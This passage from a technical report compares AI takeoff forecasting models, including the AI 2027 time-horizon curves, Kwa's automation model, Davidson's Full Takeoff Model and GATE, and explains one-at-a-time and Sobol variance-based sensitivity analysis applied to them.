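so the horizon is infinite after 40 months. The starting horizon does not appear in this sum. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) from three starting points.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 months | 22 months |
| 1 second | 77 months | 35 months |
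| 1 nanosecond | 196 months | 40 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that starts with a horizon 3.6 trillion times shorter arrives only a year and a half later.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this property in June 2025. The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. About 45% of its runs used the accelerating curve. With the central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal calculated the curve's horizon for 2030 and got a negative number with an imaginary part, because the formula has no meaning after the horizon becomes infinite. titotal also calculated that an AI with a starting horizon of a nanosecond would reach a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029.

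titotal credited a Reddit user with prompting this closer look. The user had changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The peak probably came from runs with the accelerating curve, where the change makes little difference. Runs with steady doublings needed 36 more of them, which would take 13 years at 4.5 months each without any speed-up from AI.

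Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They think the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so the whole curve should shift to the right. Under the 10% rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 196 months for its next doubling, and its horizon would become infinite after 163 years. Shifting the curve removes the absurd result, but it also means the starting horizon and the first doubling time are not independent, although the model let users change either one alone.

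#### Why the horizon might become infinite

Lifland and Kokotajlo argue for an infinite horizon mainly from METR's definition, which measures a task by how long it takes a person. Under that definition, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. If AI gets that good with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve must have a vertical asymptote. The argument fails if horizons measure some intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps in a task, because some tasks may always be too hard for a given AI.

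Even with METR's definition, the argument doesn't show where the curve starts to bend. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect long tasks to depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that carry over from one task to another, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he accepts that the 10% rule is too aggressive for shorter ones. titotal suspects that longer tasks could be harder for AI to learn because it has fewer examples of them. An amateur might finish a week-long coding job by following tutorials, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience.

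The data available in 2025 could not settle the question. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results, and both fitted almost equally well. On one, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the last, and the horizon became infinite by 2030. On the other, the growth rate rose steadily, and the horizon reached a few months in 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data.

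#### A curve between two fixed points

The same model also assumed a curve for how much AI speeds up research. The multiplier rose from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. The code interpolated the whole multiplier on a logarithmic scale, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1 this way, which gives 1.87.

titotal found the problem by running the curve backward. It gave a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI assistance made research slower than having none. Correcting the interpolation pushed the median arrival of the superhuman coder back by about nine months, with both endpoints unchanged.

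### From 2028 to 2049

The AI Futures Model kept the accelerating curve but let users change how fast it accelerates. Its "doubling difficulty growth factor", d, is the ratio of the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon to the amount needed for the previous doubling. If effective compute grows steadily, the horizon grows exponentially at d = 1, faster than that when d is below 1, and slower when d is above 1. Lifland's median was 0.92. Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that changing d could move the model's Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049.

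The factor has this much influence because the model extrapolates so far. Its developers thought a horizon of about 130 years, or 18 doublings from one hour, might be a reasonable requirement for the Automated Coder. This table assumes steady growth in effective compute, a first doubling that takes 4 months, and 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Growth factor d | From 1 hour to 1 working month | From 1 hour to 130 working years |
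|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 23 months | 39 months |
| 1 | 30 months | 72 months |
| 1.05 | 35 months | 112 months |

The gap between the highest and lowest values of d is one year for the nearer target and six for the farther one.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo switched to an exponential and kept his other inputs the same, which moved the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about 4 months, with the exponential brought it back to 2030. He wasn't sure the other inputs should stay the same, because the horizon required for the Automated Coder also depends on how one interprets very long horizons.

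Kwa's own model avoids the problem by not using time horizons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a gain (uplift minus 1) that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 18 months. The choice of curve therefore changes the result by only three months. Estimates of current uplift, which come partly from employee surveys, affect it more.

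### From capability to automation

A model also needs an equation for how much faster research goes once AI can do a given share, f, of it. Kwa's labor speed-up of 1/(1−f) is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. The table shows the result for a project that takes people 100 days.

| Share automated, f | Days of human work left | Labor speed-up | Research speed-up |
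|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 2.5 |

The values in the last column are smaller because labor is only one input to research. Each is the labor speed-up raised to the power α = 0.2, which is near the middle of the range that Kwa's assumptions allow for the returns to labor.

Raising automation from 90% to 99% multiplies the labor speed-up by ten, as much as automating the first 90% does, so the shape of the automation curve near its top matters a great deal. Kwa's curve is a logistic, an S-shape in the logarithm of effective compute, that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model uses a logistic that levels off at 105%, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of capability. The AI Futures Project chose a limit above 100% because a limit of exactly 100% would mean people always do some important coding tasks better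 than AI. Kwa calls the 105% figure "somewhat arbitrary".

The next table applies Amdahl's law to both curves. One step is the increase in effective compute that takes Kwa's curve from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range for this increase is 4.5-fold to 67-fold.

| Steps past the midpoint | Share, limit of 100% | Labor speed-up | Share, limit of 105% | Labor speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 52.5% | 2.1 |
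| 1 | 73% | 3.7 | 77% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 8.4 | 92% | 13 |
| 2.9 | 94.8% | 19 | 99.5% | 210 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 21 | 100% | no limit |

The curves are hard to tell apart for the first step or two, but in one of them human labor stops being a bottleneck after the third. Full automation comes after 2.3 steps if the limit is set at 110%, and after 4.6 steps if it is set at 101%. The AI Futures Model's speed-ups differ somewhat because it allows a little substitution between coding tasks. In that model, scarce compute for experiments keeps overall progress finite.

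Kwa's curve also rules out a software intelligence explosion within Kwa's parameter ranges. On that curve, the labor speed-up minus 1 is proportional to effective compute raised to a power v, which measures how quickly capability turns into automation. If compute and human staff stay fixed, research input grows no faster than A^(αv), where A is the level of software. Progress accelerates only if αv exceeds β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so software growth slows in every draw.

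Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative, and states that the model can't produce superexponential growth unless its inputs grow superexponentially. The model still reaches 99% automation without an explosion, at a median date of 2032, because compute and staff keep growing. If the automation curve could reach 100%, AI labor would grow with software once AI did all the work, and r > 1 could again produce an explosion.

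Like Kwa's curve, the AI Futures Project's simple extrapolation of coding uplift assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a constant rate. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches full automation, but the trend is close to exponential until then. Early data on uplift would therefore fit either version.

### Research taste beyond the human range

The AI Futures Model places AI on the scale of human research taste. In its first release, a median researcher had a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, had a taste of 3.7. The model assumes that taste is exponential in standard deviations:

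taste = 3.7^(s/3.1)

where s is the number of standard deviations above the median. AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. Together, these assumptions produce the power law with exponent m that the taste-only test uses. At m's median value of 0.248, each doubling of effective compute improves taste by 19%.

The table compares this formula with a straight line through the same two human points. No published model uses the straight line, but it fits the two points equally well.

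| Standard deviations above the median | Exponential formula | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 6.2 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
| 9.3 | 51 | 9.1 |

The formula's shape affects both whether an explosion occurs and how fast it is. In the exponential version, taste alone can keep accelerating progress if m is greater than β. In the straight-line version, taste grows only with the logarithm of effective compute, so each doubling of effective compute improves taste by a smaller percentage. For any positive β, the growing difficulty of finding ideas eventually outweighs the gains from better taste, so any acceleration from taste alone would be temporary.

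Kwa had "no idea" whether someone nine standard deviations above the median could find ideas 50 times better. One of the model's developers replied that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range, and that taste grows more slowly than that in practice because the model also limits it. In a survey with 12 responses, the gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio of the two gains was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100. This supports the formula within the human range, but the model's explosions happen beyond it.

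Kwa also questioned how the model combines the taste of different researchers. In the model, AI replaces the people it surpasses, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. Kwa thinks the best few researchers matter more than an average implies because they can set the direction for everyone else. More fundamentally, taste may not be a separate skill. Kwa's model treats coding and taste as two ends of one range, from small tasks to large ones.

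Another reader suggested that taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as research moves on. AI would then need a steady supply of new experiments to keep its taste current. The formula leaves this out because it makes taste depend only on effective compute. If the reader is right, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow improvements in taste as well as the research that taste guides.

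### Data that could separate the forms

METR's results from November 2026 are the best current test of the time-horizon curve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons at a 50% success rate were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025.

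The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated early in 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, which is also a doubling every 3.6 months. With d = 0.92 and steady growth in effective compute, the doubling time should have fallen to about 2.8 months by November. The constant rate is evidence against that much acceleration, but only weak evidence, because both estimates average over long periods and METR changed its tasks between them.

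Growth had already sped up from its pre-2024 rate of about threefold a year. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of compute spending. Kokotajlo leaned toward a similar explanation in late 2025 because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks where nobody expected superexponential growth. A one-time change in slope and the start of a superexponential curve look much alike until several more doublings have passed.

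A calculation of how long the wait could be starts from the November figures of 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Time from now | Steady doublings | Each doubling takes 8% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 270 hours | 360 hours |
| 24 months | 2,700 hours | 15,000 hours |

After one year, the curves differ by a factor of only 1.3. After two years they differ by a factor of more than five, but to measure that difference METR would need tasks that take people between one and eight working years. Kokotajlo has warned that measuring people on such long tasks becomes too expensive, which might prevent METR from seeing whether horizons were heading toward infinity.

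#### Errors that could bend the curve

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape.

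ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for one possible bias that could change the curve's shape. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, those tasks would take a typical person longer than METR measured. Recent horizons would then be too low, and the data could hide acceleration.

The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the task suite, which lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the trend steeper without any change in the AI models. A test for acceleration should therefore compare old and new models on the same tasks, with enough long tasks that the newest models still fail some.

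#### Different work, different curves

One growth equation may not fit every kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that superexponential growth has already begun on software tasks that are easy to check. AI can keep testing and correcting its work on these tasks, so an occasional bad decision rarely ruins the result.

AI does much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times longer than the figure from real work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one from Google. OpenAI's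 horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, so a constant correction factor would not make them match.

The most useful data on the automation curve would be repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up the same kind of research. If the amount by which the speedup exceeds 1 keeps doubling at regular intervals as the human share shrinks to a few percent, that would favor Kwa's curve, while shorter and shorter doubling times would favor a curve that reaches 100% automation. Kwa also suggests asking people to use older models for work they now give to newer ones, which would show how much automation each gain in capability brings.

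The AI Futures Model had made the 2026 acceleration at Anthropic very unlikely, but it isn't yet clear which of the model's equations is wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered different parameters and different modeling choices as explanations but reached no strong conclusion.

Testing the taste formula requires AI that is better than the best human researchers, because the exponential and the straight line give the same value at the top of the human range. Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, according to preliminary results from P-Zero Research that the AI Futures Project used in August. Researchers could give later models the same tests and run the experiments that each model and the best human experts choose. The value of the results would show whether taste keeps multiplying with each standard deviation or starts to level off.

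## Changing one input at a time

Most modelers look for influential inputs with a one-at-a-time analysis. They run the model once with every input at its central value. Then they move one input to a low value and a high value, holding the others at their central values, and record how far the output moves. They repeat this for each input and rank the inputs by the size of that movement, or swing. The analysis takes only 2k + 1 runs for a model with k inputs, which is 17 runs for Kwa's 8 inputs and 67 for the AI Futures Model's 33.

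### A ranking done by hand

The AI Futures Project's simple extrapolation of coding uplift has only three inputs, so a short formula gives the wait for the Automated Coder:

wait = D · log₂((U_end − 1) / (U_now − 1))

U_now is the present uplift, U_end is the uplift at the Automated Coder, and D is the time it takes for uplift minus 1 to double. Kokotajlo's medians are U_now = 2, U_end = 20 and D = 5 months, which give a wait of 21 months. The table changes one input at a time.

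| Input | Central value | Low and high values | Wait | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2 | 1.04 and 4 | 44 and 13 months | 31 months |
| Doubling time of the gain | 5 months | 3.5 and 7 months | 15 and 30 months | 15 months |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder | 20 | 10 and 32 | 16 and 25 months | 9 months |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible present uplift, based on a METR study. The 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, and such surveys also suggest the 3.5-month doubling time. The 32 is the full model's median. The 7 and the 10 are round numbers chosen for illustration.

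Present uplift has by far the largest swing, but only because its low value is so low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the uplift for all AI research labor at 1.7, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. Raising the low value to 1.7 shrinks the swing for present uplift to under 11 months and makes the doubling time's swing the largest, with the same formula and central values.

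An input's rank therefore reflects both how strongly the output responds to it and how uncertain the modeler is about it. This helps in deciding what to measure next, but it makes rankings from different models hard to compare because modelers choose ranges differently. Davidson gave each input in the Full Takeoff Model a "conservative" value that slows takeoff and an "aggressive" one that speeds it up, mostly by judgment. Kwa's ranges are also educated guesses.

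GATE offers preset inputs at the median, 5th percentile and 95th percentile of published estimates. Switching to the 5th or 95th percentile set changes many inputs at once, so it is a different test from changing one. If ten inputs were independent, the chance that all ten lay above their 95th percentiles would be about 1 in 10 trillion.

### What changes the length of a takeoff

Davidson's 2023 analysis of the Full Takeoff Model ranks seven inputs by their effect on takeoff speed:

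1. The compute needed to train fully general AI with 2020 algorithms.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is for AI to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How tightly the tasks that only people can do hold back research.
7. How far extra thinking time can replace a larger training run.

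Epoch AI programmed the model. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also by Epoch AI, describes changing one input at a time as a "superficial sensitivity analysis" and gives more weight to the Monte Carlo simulation.

The training requirement comes first because it determines how quickly companies can cross the gap by spending more. If the requirement is low, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins, and Davidson expects companies to triple that share each year. If the requirement is high, the share has already reached its limit. Davidson estimates that, without help from AI, effective compute grows about 0.7 factors of ten a year while the share is rising and 0.4 afterward.

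Halving the FLOP gap can more than halve the length of takeoff, because the same surge in spending covers a larger share of a smaller gap. A tenfold surge covers a quarter of a gap of four orders of magnitude but half of a gap of two. In Davidson's calculation without AI automation, halving the gap cuts takeoff from about 8 years to 2 or 3.

Davidson also tested the training requirement by repeating the Monte Carlo simulation with a median of about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034. This test doesn't isolate the requirement's effect, because Davidson's sampling tends to pair a low requirement with a smaller gap and faster investment growth.

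The ranking would change for a different output. Extra thinking time ranks last for takeoff speed, but adding it to the model makes general AI arrive about five years earlier with Davidson's best-guess inputs.

In the AI Futures Project's basic sensitivity analysis, takeoff length and dates also depend on different inputs. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Time-horizon inputs mostly change when takeoff starts. When one user of the model lengthened the time horizon's current doubling time to 6 months, the Automated Coder arrived about two years later, but takeoff lasted only about two months longer.

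Several other inputs could stretch this takeoff beyond 6.5 years, including the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, how much a company would slow down with a tenth of its experiment compute, the gap in taste between median and top researchers, and the speed that research would reach with unlimited coding labor. The modelers' 90% interval for research speed with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. That width is the main reason this input matters, as it was for present uplift in the example above.

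### What changes the date

The five main sliders on the AI Futures Model's website control its most influential inputs. In the December 2025 version, three inputs had especially large effects on the predicted date of the Automated Coder: how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, how long a doubling takes now, and the time horizon that the milestone requires.

The same change to one of these inputs can give different results. When Kokotajlo switched the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) to steady exponential growth, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034, but a user who made the same switch on the website got 2042. One of the developers cautioned against relying much on any such date, because it depends on other subjective inputs, such as the required horizon.

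Kwa varied the method by drawing the other inputs at random from their assumed ranges instead of fixing them at central values, then plotted the median date of 99% automation against the input under test. The median date moved most with β and with the speed at which gains in capability turn into automation. The other inputs had modest effects.

The labor share is the part of the returns to research input that comes from labor, and Kwa puts it between 12% and 35%. It has little effect on the model's results, which is surprising at first because people disagree so much about whether labor or compute limits AI research. According to METR's note on the model, the effect is small because both labor and compute are growing fast.

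As a rough illustration, suppose automation rises from 37.5% in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, to 99% in mid-2032. Human labor then becomes about 1.9 times as productive each year. Until 2029, staff also doubles every year, so effective labor grows about 3.8-fold a year while compute grows 2.6-fold. If the exponents on labor and compute add up to 0.9, research input grows 2.5-fold a year with a labor share of 12% and 2.7-fold with a share of 35%.

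If compute stopped growing, those figures would be 1.15-fold and 1.5-fold. The labor share would then matter a great deal, so Kwa's result doesn't apply to a software explosion on fixed compute.

In GATE, Erdil and colleagues say the FLOP gap is the main control on how fast automation happens. This describes how the model's equations work and is not the result of a sensitivity analysis. Once effective compute passes the level where automation begins, every tenfold increase automates the same number of tasks. If almost no tasks are automated at the start, each tenfold increase automates about 25% of all tasks when the gap is four orders of magnitude and about 12% when it is eight.

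GATE's users can also vary how easily tasks substitute for one another and how much the household values future consumption. Epoch AI warns that the program's search for the best investment path can fail for some combinations of inputs. A large swing in the output can therefore be a numerical error. When a result looks strange, Epoch AI suggests changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the output jumps.

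### The rankings side by side

| Model | Output | Inputs with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Years from 20% to 100% automation | Training requirement, then the FLOP gap |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Date of the Automated Coder | Change in difficulty per horizon doubling, present doubling time, required horizon |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Rate at which research taste improves |
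| GATE | Speed of automation | FLOP gap |
| Kwa's model | Date of 99% automation | β and the speed of automation |

The results of all four models depend heavily on how much AI must improve before it can take over the work. In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, this is the FLOP gap. In Kwa's model it is the speed of automation, and in the AI Futures Model the required horizon plays a similar role. Although the models borrow from one another, this suggests that better measurements of the required improvement would help whichever model one prefers.

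Some differences come from what each model takes as given. The training requirement tops Davidson's list but has no direct counterpart among Kwa's influential inputs. Davidson had to use evidence such as comparisons with the brain to guess how far away full automation was. Kwa, writing in 2026, could set the current position on the automation curve from an estimate of how much AI research was already automated.

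The returns to software research are the fourth most influential input in Davidson's model, while the related parameter β is among the top two in Kwa's. Software probably matters more in Kwa's model because it initially improves fivefold a year while compute grows 2.6-fold. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, software initially doubles only about every 2.5 years, so more of the progress comes from spending and better chips.

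Changing a model's structure can also change which assumptions affect its results most. In August 2026, when the AI Futures Project based its forecast on coding uplift, the curve that the time horizon follows stopped being a leading source of disagreement about the date. A sensitivity analysis of the December version could not have shown this, because it would have changed the numbers but kept the equations. Erdil and colleagues make the same point about GATE, whose equations leave out the supply of data and competition between AI companies.

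### Two inputs that matter only together

A one-at-a-time analysis can miss the most important inputs in a model. Take a software explosion on fixed compute, with equal weights on labor and compute and ideas that get harder to find. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, there is no explosion if σ is below 1, and at σ = 1 there is one only if r is above 2. Suppose the central values are r = 1.5 and σ = 0.8, and the high values are r = 2.5 and σ = 1. Raising either input alone to its high value produces no explosion, but raising both does.

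| | r = 1.5 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.8 | no explosion | no explosion |
| σ = 1 | no explosion | explosion |

At σ = 0.8, research input cannot exceed 16 times its starting level. At σ = 1, doubling the software doubles the AI labor, which gives half a doubling of research input. This half doubling produces 0.75 further doublings of software if r = 1.5, so progress slows, and 1.25 if r = 2.5, so progress accelerates.

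A modeler who started from the central values and raised r alone, then σ alone, would see no explosion either time, so both inputs would score zero. If the central values were instead r = 2.5 and σ = 1, lowering either input would stop the explosion, and both would look decisive. The equations and the four possible outcomes are the same in both cases, and only the starting point differs.

Kwa concludes that 99% automation comes after 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date is about 2034. Slow automation alone pushes the date to 2036 only if AI must become more than 37 times as efficient to go from automating 50% of the work to 73%.

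An interaction can also change the size of an effect without determining whether there is one. In the earlier example of a time horizon growing from one hour to 130 working years, the first doubling took 4 months, and steady doublings took 33 months longer in total than doublings that each took 8% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 8 months, the difference is 66 months. So the shape of the curve matters twice as much to a modeler who estimates today's doubling time at 8 months as to one who estimates it at 4.

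### How few combinations it tries

The method tries very few of the possible combinations of inputs. Rescale each input so that its central value is 0 and its low and high values are −1 and 1. All the combinations then form a square for two inputs, a cube for three, and a higher-dimensional cube for more. Every run in a one-at-a-time analysis lies within a distance of 1 from the center, so it falls inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. For an even number of inputs k, the ball's share of the cube's volume is

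(π/4)^(k/2) / (k/2)!

| Inputs | Runs needed | Corners of the cube | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 79% |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 52% |
| 8 (Kwa's model) | 17 | 256 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 | 0.25% |
| 33 (AI Futures Model) | 67 | 8.6 billion | about 1 part in 5 quadrillion |

Even these shares overstate the coverage, because the runs lie only on straight lines through the center of the ball. No run is more than 1 unit from the center. With ten inputs, the corners, where every input is extreme, are 3.2 units away. Most other combinations are also outside the ball, since a typical random draw lies about 1.8 units from the center if the inputs vary independently and evenly across their ranges.

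Drawing the other inputs at random, as Kwa did, covers much more of the input space. But the median over those draws can hide an effect that appears only in some of them. If a high β delays automation a lot when automation is slow but very little when it is fast, the plot shows a moderate delay. Separating an input's own effect from its interactions requires a variance-based method.

A one-at-a-time analysis can also produce combinations that the modeler considers impossible. If Davidson's training requirement falls to 10^30 operations while the gap stays at its central value of 4 factors of ten, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks after training with 10^26 operations. Davidson judged that even 10^27 would not be enough.

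In the Monte Carlo simulation, Davidson redrew any combination of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 factors of ten to 3.3 and the median takeoff from about 5 years to about 4. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff further, to about 3 years. A one-at-a-time analysis measures every change in the results from the central run, whose 5-year takeoff is about 2 years longer than that median.

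## Variance-based analysis

A variance-based analysis varies every input at once and then divides the variance of the output among the inputs. It starts from a Monte Carlo simulation, so it covers combinations of inputs that a one-at-a-time analysis misses. The resulting shares are called Sobol indices.

### First-order and total indices

Let Y be the model's output, X_j one of its inputs and V(Y) the variance of the output across all the random draws. The first-order index of X_j is

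S_j = V(E[Y | X_j]) / V(Y)

E[Y | X_j] is the average output at a given value of X_j while the other inputs vary. If this average changes a lot as X_j changes, the index S_j is large. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2022) describes S_j as the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone could fix X_j.

The total index also counts what the input does in combination with others:

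T_j = E[V(Y | all inputs except X_j)] / V(Y)

The total-order index T_j is the fraction of the output variance that would remain, on average, if every input except j were known exactly. It equals 1 minus the first-order index of all the other inputs taken as a group. If the inputs are independent, T_j is at least as large as the first-order index S_j, and the difference comes from interactions between input j and the others.

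In the earlier example, two inputs matter only together. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5, σ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, and an explosion needs the high value of both. The chance of an explosion is then 1/4. A yes-or-no output with probability p has variance p(1−p), which is 3/16 here. The chance is 1/2 when r is high and 0 when r is low, and the variance of those two values is 1/16, so the first-order index of r is (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3. By symmetry, σ also has a first-order index of 1/3. Their interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance, so each input has a total index of 2/3.

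A one-at-a-time analysis of the same model made both inputs look either irrelevant or decisive, depending on the starting point. Sobol indices avoid this problem because they don't use a starting point, but they vary with the probabilities assigned to the inputs. If the modeler becomes 90% sure that σ is 1, the first-order index of r rises to 0.82 and that of σ falls to 0.09, even though the equations are unchanged.

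*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) compares the two methods on benchmark networks and finds that their results can differ significantly.

### Estimating the indices

Modelers usually estimate both indices by drawing two independent tables of inputs, A and B. Each has N rows, one per run, and k columns, one per input. For each input, they make a hybrid table by copying A and replacing that input's column with the one from B.

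A row of A and the same row of the hybrid differ only in X_j. Any difference between their outputs comes from that input, which gives an estimate of the total index:

T_j ≈ [sum over rows of (Y_A − Y_hybrid)²] / (2N · V(Y))

Each row of B shares only X_j with the same row of the hybrid, so the correlation between their outputs estimates the first-order index of X_j. Statisticians call this a pick-freeze design because the analyst picks an input, freezes it and redraws the rest.

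A, B and the k hybrids together take N(k+2) runs (*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, 2022). Estimating every possible interaction separately takes about 2^k · N runs (*On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitivity Analysis*, 2025). The table uses N = 1,000.

| Model | Inputs | One-at-a-time | First-order and total indices | Every interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
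| Tadepalli's model | 6 | 13 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| Kwa's model | 8 | 17 | 10,000 | 256,000 |
| AI Futures Model | 33 | 67 | 35,000 | 8.6 trillion |

If one run took a second, 35,000 runs would take just under ten hours on a single processor. The error in a first-order index is inversely proportional to the square root of N and is roughly 0.03 at N = 1,000. That is accurate enough to distinguish an index of 0.45 from one of 0.11, but not 0.02 from 0.01.

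Methods that need fewer runs can screen out unimportant inputs before a full analysis. The Morris method repeats a one-at-a-time analysis from R random starting points, which takes R(k+1) runs for a model with k inputs, or 340 runs for 33 inputs and ten starting points. An input whose effect varies a lot between starting points either interacts with other inputs or has a nonlinear effect, but the method doesn't distinguish between the two.

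Another approach averages the squared slope of the output with respect to each input. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) shows that this average gives an upper limit on the total index. In one test with eight inputs, the limits ranked the inputs correctly, but the limit for the most important input was 3.8, while its true total index was 0.79. Slopes don't work for a yes-or-no output, which is flat everywhere except where the answer changes.

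### Tadepalli's simulation

Tadepalli's study appears to be the only published variance-based analysis of a takeoff model. It asks whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, which in this model requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. In terms of the measured inputs, the returns are

efficiency returns = e / g

capability returns = t · s · h / ((1−σ) · g)

| Input | Central value | Range | Distribution |
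|---|---|---|---|
| e, growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
| g, growth of research labor | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| h, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| s, share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
| t, tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
| σ, elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform |

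The three growth rates are in log points a year. The tail index describes how research hours divide between short and long tasks. At 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli estimated the index from METR's timings of people doing 96 tasks, but only 15 of those tasks took longer than the estimate's four-hour threshold. Lowering the threshold to one hour gives 0.52, the bottom of the range.

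Tadepalli drew all six inputs independently, 200,000 times. The draws divide as follows:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions met (explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither met | 7% |

The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. If the two were independent, both would hold in about 48%. The actual share is slightly higher because g appears in both formulas, so slower growth in research labor raises both returns.

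The efficiency returns are lower than the capability returns in 80% of draws. This result is more robust than the 49% figure because it doesn't depend on whether either return is above or below 1, and g cancels out of the comparison. The capability returns have a central value of 3.45 but a median of only 2.01 across the draws, partly because σ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.83, and the midpoint of that range, 0.42, is well below σ's central value of 0.61. The lower of the two returns has a median of 0.99, with 95% of draws between 0.44 and 2.21.

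### Where the uncertainty comes from

Tadepalli reports these first-order indices for whether an explosion occurs:

| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency progress (e) | 0.45 |
| Research labor growth (g) | 0.11 |
| Tail index (t) | 0.02 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.02 |
| Software share (s) | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth (h) | 0.00 |
| All inputs except efficiency progress, jointly | 0.24 |

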